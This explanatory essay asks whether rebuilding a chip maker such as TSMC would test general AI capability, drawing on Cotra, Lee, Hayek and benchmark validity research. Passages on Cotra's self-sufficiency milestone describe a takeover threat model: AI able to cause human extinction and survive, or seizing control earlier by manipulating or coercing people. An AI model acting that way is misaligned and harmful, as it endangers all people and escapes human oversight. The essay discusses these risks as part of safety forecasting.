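# Is replicating a complex high-tech organization a meaningful test of general AI capability?

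## What the question asks

Some people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) judge how advanced a system is by whether it could rebuild or run a complex company, commonly a chipmaker. Suppose someone gives an AI system money, a site and a few years to rebuild Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. The system succeeds if it ships working chips at a tolerable price by the end of that time. The outcome would be easy to check, but people disagree about what it would reveal about the system's general capability.

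In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagined that everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific about a particular machine. An AI that failed to rebuild TSMC might also lack that knowledge and still be highly intelligent. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, replied that AI companies would probably have trained their systems on that knowledge already, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. Or the systems might learn so quickly from textbooks and experiments that they could work out the missing parts themselves. Someone who expects AI to learn that well would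 see a failure to rebuild TSMC as a lack of ability.

What counts as success is also open to dispute. An AI that rebuilt the organization from its complete internal records would show different abilities from one that started with public textbooks and raw materials.

### General AI capability

General AI capability, more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of an AI system to do, or learn to do, the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ in ways that change the answer to the TSMC question. A short METR briefing compares several. The earliest, from 1997, describes systems that rival the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.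 Other definitions use an economic result, such as $100 billion in profits. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme sets levels by comparison with skilled people. As the writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile.

Making chips is industrial and economically valuable, so the 1997 and 2018 definitions seem to cover much of what TSMC does. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Hardly any well-educated adult could run a chip factory, so a system could be an AGI in this sense and still fail to do what TSMC does.

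Many arguments that look factual come from differences like these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences. In 2023 a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early model, and others disputed the claim. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

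The definition of general AI capability includes the words "or learn to do," so an AI system counts as able to do a job it could learn. Likewise, a gifted engineer can't repair the machines on her first day at TSMC, but under this definition she has the ability if she could learn the job. The definition doesn't specify how long the learning may take or who may teach the system.

### Tacit knowledge and know-how

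Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use in their work that they have not put into words or documents, and perhaps cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it.

In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita, now Panasonic, was developing a home bread-making machine, and its engineers struggled to mechanize the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the machine's software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating the baker for some time, she noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. The team then spent a year on trial and error before a prototype could make the same movement, which they achieved partly by adding ribs inside the dough case.

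Tanaka and the engineers codified the baker's know-how. Codification means turning know-how into documents, data, software or machine settings that others can use, and it can involve very little writing. The baker's twist was built into the shape of a container, and the person who buys the machine doesn't have to know about the twist.

Lee's example from the chip industry is that a specific machine needs specific settings to avoid a specific problem. Some of this knowledge could be written in a sentence or two, but the technician has never had a reason to do so, or the employer keeps it secret. Other parts may resemble the baker's twist, which took an observer to spot. Knowledge that has not been written down is different from knowledge that cannot be, and the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge more finely, by why it stays tacit.

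Firm-level know-how is the ability to produce something that lies in a firm's routines, teams and equipment rather than in any one person. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) describe a production engineer who needs information from the design department, approval from the finance department to buy parts, and a decision from a manager before going ahead with a plan. Each of these people could explain their own part, but none could do the whole job. When one of them leaves, the replacement learns from those who remain, so a firm can keep an ability for decades while its staff turns over. Lee's thought experiment removes everyone at once, so no one who has the knowledge is left to teach it.

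### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips. Its machines build the chips on thin silicon discs called wafers by repeatedly depositing a layer of material, printing a pattern on it with light, etching the pattern in and cleaning the surface. An engineer who develops AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States describes the scale in a post titled *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Its hundreds or thousands of specialized machines perform thousands of process steps, and a single wafer can take months to go through them. Automated equipment already does nearly all of this work, and people mostly maintain and repair the equipment.

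Yield is the share of the chips made that work. If a chip has to survive *n* steps and survives each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the yield is *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and a survival rate of 99.9% at each, only about 37% of chips work. At 99.99% per step, about 90% do. Real steps also interfere with one another. In the Samsung engineer's example, a changed setting at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Many faults appear only when the fab runs at full volume, so part of what a new fab needs to know can be learned only by running it. Engineers run wafers, find out what failed, adjust the process and repeat, which has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge.

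### Four tests that people run together

"Could an AI rebuild a chip maker?" can refer to at least four tests, and the difficulty of each comes from a different place.

An AI could copy a firm's product, such as a chip, by designing an equivalent circuit and sending the design to the fab that made the original. This would show a good deal about the AI's skill in chip design, but all the manufacturing know-how would remain with the people and machines at that fab.

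An AI can also run a simulated firm or work inside one. Scored tests of this kind are called organization benchmarks. Todd's examples of hard tasks include a smaller one of this kind, managing a vending machine while someone tries to scam the manager. Simulations are cheap, and researchers can repeat them as often as they like, but they depend on what their designers put in. Barres and colleagues note that benchmark designers commonly use language models to play the other people in an organization, and that it is still unclear whether these stand-ins are valid. Similarly, a simulated fab can contain only the defects its programmers already know about.

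The organization-replication test proper requires the AI to restore an existing organization's ability to produce its output, which is harder to fake. A rebuilt TSMC whose wafers yielded almost no working chips would hardly count. The test depends heavily on what the AI starts with, so two people can agree on the phrase "rebuild TSMC" and have quite different tests in mind. Lee's scenario leaves the machines and textbooks in place. Another version might add the company's maintenance logs, let the AI hire former employees, or give it only public information.

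Sustaining a whole industrial base without humans goes far beyond replicating a single company. TSMC buys its most advanced printing machines from ASML, the only maker of them, so an AI that rebuilt TSMC could keep ordering from ASML. An AI that had to live without people would also need to do ASML's work, run the quartz mines and power stations, and supply the robots that repair them. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls a population of AI systems that could do this self-sufficient, and prefers forecasting self-sufficiency to forecasting AGI. She points out that self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as raw ability. If AI systems could run the power stations but people still do, the AI population isn't self-sufficient.

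### Construct validity and two kinds of error

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and applies it to AI benchmarks because they too measure abstract qualities indirectly.

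*Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into several parts, and a replication test does better on some than on others. Face validity is whether a test looks right at first glance. Rebuilding TSMC looks like something only a very able system could do, which is much of its appeal as a test. Content validity is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the quality being tested. A chip maker needs a great deal of engineering, purchasing and management but little medicine or teaching, so the test covers a wide range of human cognitive work but falls some way short of all of it. Discriminant validity is whether the results are unaffected by things the test is not supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a failure of this kind when it compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. One score presented as a measure of social bias ranked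 the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Similarly, a replication test might rank AI systems by how much of a firm's private information their developers had obtained.

One way a test of general capability can go wrong is by failing a system that is generally capable. In Lee's example of the vanished chip workers, the people who remain have, by definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Yet if he is right that recovery would take decades, they would fail any replication test with a ten-year deadline.

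The opposite error is to pass a system that is not generally capable. Chess is the classic example. Lee's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the old expectation that great chess would require abstract concepts and flexible strategy. A special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. Professional exams have the same problem. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the chip case, a system that developers have trained extensively on the records of a single fab might run that fab well and be useless anywhere else.

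How much a result should change an observer's confidence depends on how often capable systems fail the test and narrow ones pass it. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be generally capable or narrow. If a capable system would pass the TSMC test 20% of the time, because the know-how is so hard to acquire, and a narrow one would pass 1% of the time, a pass should raise the observer's confidence that the system is capable from 50% to about 95%, while a failure should lower it only to about 45%. If the firm's records were instead available to everyone, so that a capable system passed 90% of the time and a narrow one 50%, a pass should raise confidence only to about 64%, and a failure should lower it to about 17%. These pass rates are invented. The real ones depend on how much of a chip maker's know-how an outsider can recover from documents, machines and trial runs.

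## The case that it is a meaningful test

People who favour replication tests think hardly any narrow system could rebuild a chip maker, so a pass would be strong evidence of general capability. They also think the usual ways of judging AI no longer settle arguments.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, how far away AGI was. Fridman defined AGI, in a way he himself called ridiculous, as an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang replied that AGI had already arrived, because Fridman's definition didn't require the company to last. He said an AI might make a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

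Huang declared AGI again in September, after OpenAI released its Astra model. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the economist Basil Halperin disagreed. Halperin said nobody had achieved AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult. He had just asked a recent OpenAI model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The two men may not disagree much about what the models can do.

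*A Definition of AGI* calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost", and Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how this happens. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. Supporters of replication tests expect a working chip factory to be much harder to dismiss in this way.

### What short tasks leave out

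Most AI benchmarks use tasks that a person could finish in minutes or hours. OpenAI's GDPval is among the most realistic, with job tasks that hundreds of experts helped write. Models matched the experts soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI stayed small. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes this gap to the benchmark's approach. Supporters of the organization test argue that a job contains more than its separate tasks, though slow adoption could also explain part of the gap.

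Short tasks don't test whether AI can carry out long projects. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and by March 2026 it was running out of long ones. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model then available succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly 12 hours. The true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Writing tasks that last for months, and paying people to attempt them for comparison, would be slow and expensive. Replicating an existing company is a task of that length, and people have already shown that such a company can be built.

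Long tasks also differ in kind from short ones. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a business decision rarely has a single correct answer that anyone can verify in advance, and its consequences may take months or years to appear. Benchmarks also seldom measure coordination because, as Barres and colleagues note, their designers supply the goal, the information and the authority that an employee would have to get from other people.

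Learning on the job may be the largest omission. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5, then a leading model, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers were compensating by giving models huge amounts of text at once, but according to the paper, this workaround will probably fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. In January 2026, Cotra cited the same weakness as one reason AI agents did worse than people on long, open-ended projects while beating experts on one-shot tasks.

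A working organization needs all these abilities at the same time. An average score can hide the lack of one. On the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, for example, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. But a chip maker whose AI engineers design excellent experiments won't raise its yield if they forget each month which machine caused last month's defects.

One response to the vague definitions is to measure the separate abilities more carefully. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. These comparisons would show which ability a system lacked much more clearly than a rebuilt factory would. But the researchers say that such tests can't replace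 end-to-end evaluations of a system in the work it will do.

Finally, outsiders can check the result by counting the working chips and seeing what they cost to make. Fridman's definition was also easy to check, but it specified a price but no product, so a lucky app could meet it. Requiring the output of a particular existing firm removes that loophole.

### Cotra's proposal

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning from one company to everything that AI systems depend on. She wrote it in January 2026, after a commentator claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument was worth having and wrote that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down".

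Cotra's alternative is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Planned Obsolescence describes what this would take. The AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the machinery that keeps them running. At first they might multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would need to build more chips, buildings and power plants. As sources of energy and raw materials ran out, they would have to find others, and they might have to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry or prepare for a geomagnetic storm. Cotra thinks they would need to discover new science to do this. She also expects such a population to train much more capable successors, but leaves that out of the definition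 to keep the threshold low.

The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had already proposed something similar. Coinlive reported that he would count AI as AGI if it could continue civilization by itself after all humans vanished and it had been loaded into robot bodies. His definition assumes the AI is given those bodies, while Cotra requires that the robots already exist, and much of the dispute over her milestone comes from that difference.

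She prefers AI self-sufficiency to AGI as a milestone for two main reasons. First, people can agree on bland phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" while meaning very different things by them, whereas a detailed description of the consequences exposes their disagreements. Second, she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without people would destroy itself, so self-sufficiency marks the point from which AI could cause human extinction and survive. She adds that AI might seize control earlier by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work, so developers shouldn't wait for this milestone before putting safeguards in place.

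Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she thinks the machines would probably carry on for centuries. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which puts him between them if full automation is roughly the same milestone. Cotra welcomes differences this large because she wants a target that makes them visible.

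By March she thought her January predictions about software had been much too cautious, which is some evidence that she isn't prone to overestimating AI. But Lee's doubts are mostly about how dexterous robots' hands are, how often robots break and what they cost to repair. Progress on software tasks is weak evidence about any of these.

Unlike rebuilding TSMC, Cotra's milestone also can't be tested in practice, because the test would require everyone to be dead. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help here and there, and nobody can tell whether those people are necessary.

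### How many people the machines still need

Cotra therefore derives weaker milestones from the full one, and thinks some of them will matter more to policymakers. These milestones vary by how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether those people need special skills. In her example, a thousand unskilled workers sustain an AI population, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them.

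Lee agreed that an AI could direct a whole society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what robots can't. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary today, and she would like researchers to map the work and track the number as it falls. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few people who had been coerced or had chosen to help it.

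A test in which unskilled workers follow an AI's instructions through earpieces may be more useful for judging general capability than one that requires the AI to be fully self-sufficient. The workers would supply the dexterity and perception that robots still lack but none of the expertise, so they could run a fab only if the AI knew how. If they failed, the limits of robotics would not be the reason.

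### From barely working to better off alone

An AI that could barely run a factory without people is very different from one that people would only slow down. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, an April 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes the two by asking how output in each sector of the economy would change if all the people, or all the AI, were removed. Let *B* be output when people and AI both work, *A* output when AI works alone, and *P* output when people work alone.

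- **Adequacy** is the first point at which *A* is above zero. AI can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which *A* is greater than *P*, so that losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which *A* is greater than *B*. People have become a cost, and output rises when they leave.

Automation hasn't reached even adequacy in farming, because no tractor runs a farm by itself. Harvests would fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people. In chess, automation has reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use a computer alone, since a human partner would at best agree with all its moves.

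Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which covers chips, fabs, power plants and everything else AI runs on. In April she thought AI research was close to adequacy and might even have reached it. She guessed that parity would follow a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AI systems to learn new skills, including chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

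Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median time until it arrives. She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. A replication test also needs a threshold. An AI that rebuilt TSMC and shipped a handful of chips at a ruinous price would have reached adequacy, while one that matched the old company's output and costs would have done far more.

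The first AI systems able to do a company's research might also go unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. A replication test would help reveal them, because running it requires removing the people who normally do the work.

### Organizations as the last stage

Several accounts of AI progress put running an organization at or near the end. In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last being AI that can do an organization's work. OpenAI put itself at the first level and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the list left out AGI, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI expected AGI before, at or after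 the fifth level. Google DeepMind's rival scale, which ranks systems against skilled people, has no level for organizations.

Zeng and colleagues shorten the sequence to three stages in the MiniCorp paper of October 2026, which introduces a simulated online retailer run by AI agents. Chatbots answer questions, autonomous agents complete long tasks that someone gives them, and at the stage of organizational autonomy, a group of agents sets its own strategy, divides up the work and keeps a company in business and profitable. Zeng and colleagues call a company that runs itself "the last mile toward enterprise AGI". *From Skills to Talent* (2026) likewise predicts that the next stage of progress will come more from how agents are organized than from the skills of each one.

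*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the organization later still, treating fully automated corporations as one way many AGI agents might together become a superintelligence far beyond any individual human. If that order is right, a system could be an AGI and still be unable to run a company, just as no engineer can run TSMC alone. Passing a replication test would then show more than general capability, and failing it would not rule out general capability. These sequences are proposals, though, and so far they come without evidence that the stages must occur in this order. A company of agents might succeed through careful division of labour while each agent remained quite limited.

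### Ability, machines and permission

The most serious weakness in Cotra's milestone is that it depends on what people have built and allowed as well as what AI can do. An AI population with all the necessary ability could still fail because people hadn't made enough robots or hadn't handed over the work.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) recommend that definitions of AGI focus on potential and leave deployment out. As The Decoder summarized their view, showing that a system can do the required tasks should be enough. They argue that requiring deployment adds non-technical obstacles, such as law, social attitudes and safety concerns. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for use inside a large enterprise, similarly rates what an agent can do on one scale and how much autonomy it may have on another. The ability rating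 informs the decision about autonomy but doesn't settle it.

Cotra sees the test's dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about something important, and she wants the forecast to reflect that disagreement.

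Lee's experience as a reporter suggests longer delays. About six years before their conversation, he saw small delivery robots working on a university campus in Virginia, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. As far as he could tell, the hardware needed no major breakthrough. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Fabs may well automate faster, because demand for AI chips is enormous and lunch deliveries have thin margins. But we can't infer much from either case about how long a chip maker would take, and Cotra herself calls the question an open research problem.

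The date AI becomes self-sufficient depends on when it gains the ability and how long people then take to deploy it. If it hasn't happened by 2036, that alone won't show whether the AI or the robots fell short. This is a defect in a measure of general capability, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to know when AI could survive without us, since that requires both adequate AI and adequate robots.

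A test on a single company has less of this problem, because whoever runs the test can provide the money, the site and the machines, and can let the AI sign contracts and hire people. The know-how of TSMC's engineers is much harder to provide, and Lee objects that an AI could fail solely because it lacks that know-how.

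## The case that it tests access to knowledge, not ability

Lee explained the reasoning behind this objection in a 2023 essay on chess and superintelligence in his newsletter, Understanding AI. When he was a student in 2001, he and two classmates wrote a chess program that checkmated their professor. It listed every possible four-move sequence, scored the resulting positions and worked backwards to the best move. More computing power makes a program like that stronger, because the rules are simple and both players can see the whole board. Lee thinks most important cognitive work is different, because someone who runs an organization or invents a technology needs knowledge at least as much as processing power.

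The same chips can work on any problem, but knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help an AI system design rockets. Lee therefore expects the best AI for designing chips to come from chip companies or their partners, because much economically important knowledge is in people's heads and private databases.

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the general capacity to learn and solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the competence that comes from prior learning. A bright student in her first physics course may have a lot of fluid intelligence and still be bad at physics problems. General AI capability includes the ability to learn, but an organization-replication test with a short deadline mostly measures crystallized intelligence, in a subject that only a few companies can teach.

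Lee was arguing that no single AI would take over the world, and he didn't discuss tests. He thought AI might well surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but that such a system would still need to find out what the chip companies know. He didn't claim that human minds have some ingredient that machines can't reproduce.

### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could ever have the facts it needed to plan a whole economy, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's minds. He thought a panel of well-chosen experts might master scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers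 are about to sail half empty. Hayek also pointed out how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training.

Some of what Hayek wrote about factories applies directly to chip makers. Businesses with the same technical facilities can produce at very different costs, so owning the right machines doesn't determine how well a plant runs. Even a highly mechanized plant depends on its surroundings to meet unexpected needs, from roof tiles to stationery.

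Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", because the statistics that reach a central office omit local details. This argument applies less to an AI that runs the factory itself, since it could read the sensors and notice an idle machine. Much of the knowledge Hayek described also goes out of date quickly. Whoever replaced TSMC would need to learn which of its own machines were idle, not which of TSMC's had been idle the week before.

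Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* argues that the problem Hayek described isn't only one of scattered facts. Some knowledge depends on long experience of a particular setting. A bank manager may sense from a client's posture and speech that something is wrong with a loan, without being able to list the cues. Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. A replication test requires less of this second kind of knowledge, because the original firm has already shown that its product can be made and sold. But a new fab would still have to discover many of its own settings by running wafers.

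### The vanished workers

Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers isolates the value of knowledge better than any real case could, because the people who remain lack only what the missing workers knew. The time they would need to restart the fabs shows how much that knowledge mattered.

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee called his estimate of decades only "quite possible", and later said he didn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to hold a strong view. He thought there were similar cases throughout the economy. He also acknowledged that AI might by then have automated so much routine work that some system would already have the information the others needed.

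His 50-year median for self-sufficient AI rests mainly on his doubts about robots, and he mentioned missing knowledge as "one other factor". He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human characteristics to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He compares this to Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard.

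Cotra recalled Lee writing on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. Lee thought AI systems might fall short of Cotra's milestone for decades after becoming generally capable.

### Capable people fail too

If people with general intelligence fail a test, an AI's failure on the same test can't show that it lacks general intelligence. The vanished workers are imaginary, but real engineers, companies and governments have also struggled to reproduce what other organizations do.

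Taiwan's competitors in chipmaking are an example. *TSIA 30* (Yu, 2026) describes a dense, specialized network of manufacturers in Taiwan that they still find difficult to replicate. *Six decades in the making* (Yu, 2026) reports that the industry pioneer Shih Chin-Tay, speaking at the 30th anniversary of Taiwan's chip industry association, attributed the island's strength to six decades of cumulative learning. Speakers at an industry's anniversary have reason to emphasize how hard it is to copy. Six decades is also how long Taiwan took to reach the frontier, and someone copying a finished process might need much less time.

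Know-how was hard to copy in older industries too. Writing in the Taipei Times in 2026, Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, recalled that Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union sent delegations to see Henry Ford's factories. They couldn't learn from blueprints how Ford's workers sequenced tasks and solved daily problems. Toyota's production system was similarly hard to copy because it depended on routines and habits as well as equipment. Frey adds that industries wouldn't cluster in places like Silicon Valley if know-how travelled easily. His Ford example also gives some reason for optimism about acquiring know-how, since the delegations evidently expected to learn a lot by watching. An AI with cameras in a working fab might also learn this way, but in Lee's scenario there would be no one left for it to watch.

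*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the economic historian Paul David's work on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners could buy the technology, but they gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

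These cases make failure weak evidence against human-level ability, but it can still be evidence against greater ability. Suppose the rest of humanity would need 30 years to restart the fabs, and a test gives an AI system ten. If learning speed is all that matters, a failure shows that the system learns less than three times as fast as people do, which is compatible with general capability. A system that learned 100 times as fast should have passed. Cotra's forecast assumes big increases in overall AI intelligence, so a failure would be evidence that the AI was not the kind of system she expects, even though it would not show that the AI was less capable than people.

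### Capital, law and slow experiments

An AI could know everything TSMC's engineers know and still fail for lack of money, suppliers, permits or time. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this point to OpenAI's definition of AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an AI meets that definition depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. For instance, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think we shouldn't and won't allow this, however capable the system is. They call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs.

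Capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, differs from power, the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. A chip maker needs a good deal of power in this sense, because it buys land, hires staff and signs contracts with suppliers.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan doubted that there could be a fixed ability to run a successful company, because success means having an edge over competitors. If one copy of an AI system is good at business, other companies can use copies of it too. Cotra agreed that the standard for success would keep changing, since an AI starting a company would have to compete with people who also had AI advice. This is a serious problem for a test that requires profit, but less serious for one that counts working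 chips, because a wafer doesn't become harder to process when a rival improves.

Physical experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter is. Lee mentions that Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and correction. The cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each version could drive.

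The engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab has estimated the effect of this limit. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed from tomorrow, and capable humanoid robots arrived as well, the engineer estimates that leading-edge chip capacity would grow by about 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. Concrete still takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear, and ASML's most advanced printing machines arrive 12 to 18 months after a customer orders them.

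The engineer calls the estimate a guess. It covers a short period, over which a small effect is likely because fabs take so long to build that most of those opening in the next two years are already under construction. We can infer little from it about what AI could do in ten years, and it concerns the growth of an existing industry, not the rebuilding of a lost one.

It also fits awkwardly with Lee's argument. The engineer expects AI to take over the work of process engineers and yield engineers, and says technicians can qualify in eight weeks to two years. On this account, the delays come from equipment, construction and wafer runs, and expertise is relatively easy to supply. But the training requires teachers, whom Lee's thought experiment removes.

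### Cotra's replies

Cotra's first reply to Lee was that companies will already have trained AI on the know-how. Whether they do depends on how much they would gain, and Lee wasn't sure the incentive was strong. Automation would save the salaries of several thousand workers, but he doubted it would make a fab run dramatically faster, because machines already do most of the routine work. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that plans to make chips in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity, and that the financial gain would come from building more fabs.

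Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suggested that the main obstacle might be moving tacit knowledge from Taiwan to America. If he is right, his objection partly supports Cotra's reply, because the harder it is to move experts' knowledge, the more a company would pay for AI that could use it anywhere.

TSMC is already putting some of its knowledge into AI. *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has previewed AI agents with "foundry expertise" (a foundry makes chips to other firms' designs). The kit is meant to speed up chip development as manufacturing processes grow more complex. Lee predicted this in 2023, writing that chip companies would help make the best AI for their own field. It also fits Cotra's view that companies will codify what they know if it pays. However, Lee had in mind the kind of knowledge needed to repair a faulty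 machine on the night shift, which is a different job from speeding up chip development.

Other companies may be less willing or less able to do the same. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that organizations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and that the law sometimes forbids it. Frey argues that filling workplaces with cameras and microphones to capture know-how would conflict with European privacy law, and that the people being recorded might not cooperate. Collier asked Cotra about the thousands of obscure suppliers whose work may not be worth automating one at a time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work of most of them, much as AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training.

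If this reply is correct, it supports Cotra's forecast but weakens the replication test as a measure of ability, because a narrow system trained on TSMC's own know-how might pass.

Her other reply, that a good enough learner could work out the missing parts by trial and error, doesn't have this problem. An AI that rebuilt a chip maker this way, without the old firm's records, would have shown a great deal of general capability.

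Narayanan's main objection is that learning often has to happen inside real organizations doing real work. He and Kapoor expect the process to need repeating in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organization, because so much organizational knowledge is tacit. In a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra asked whether AI might instead learn how to learn quickly by practising on games, code and simulations. Narayanan agreed that success with this approach, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against his view.

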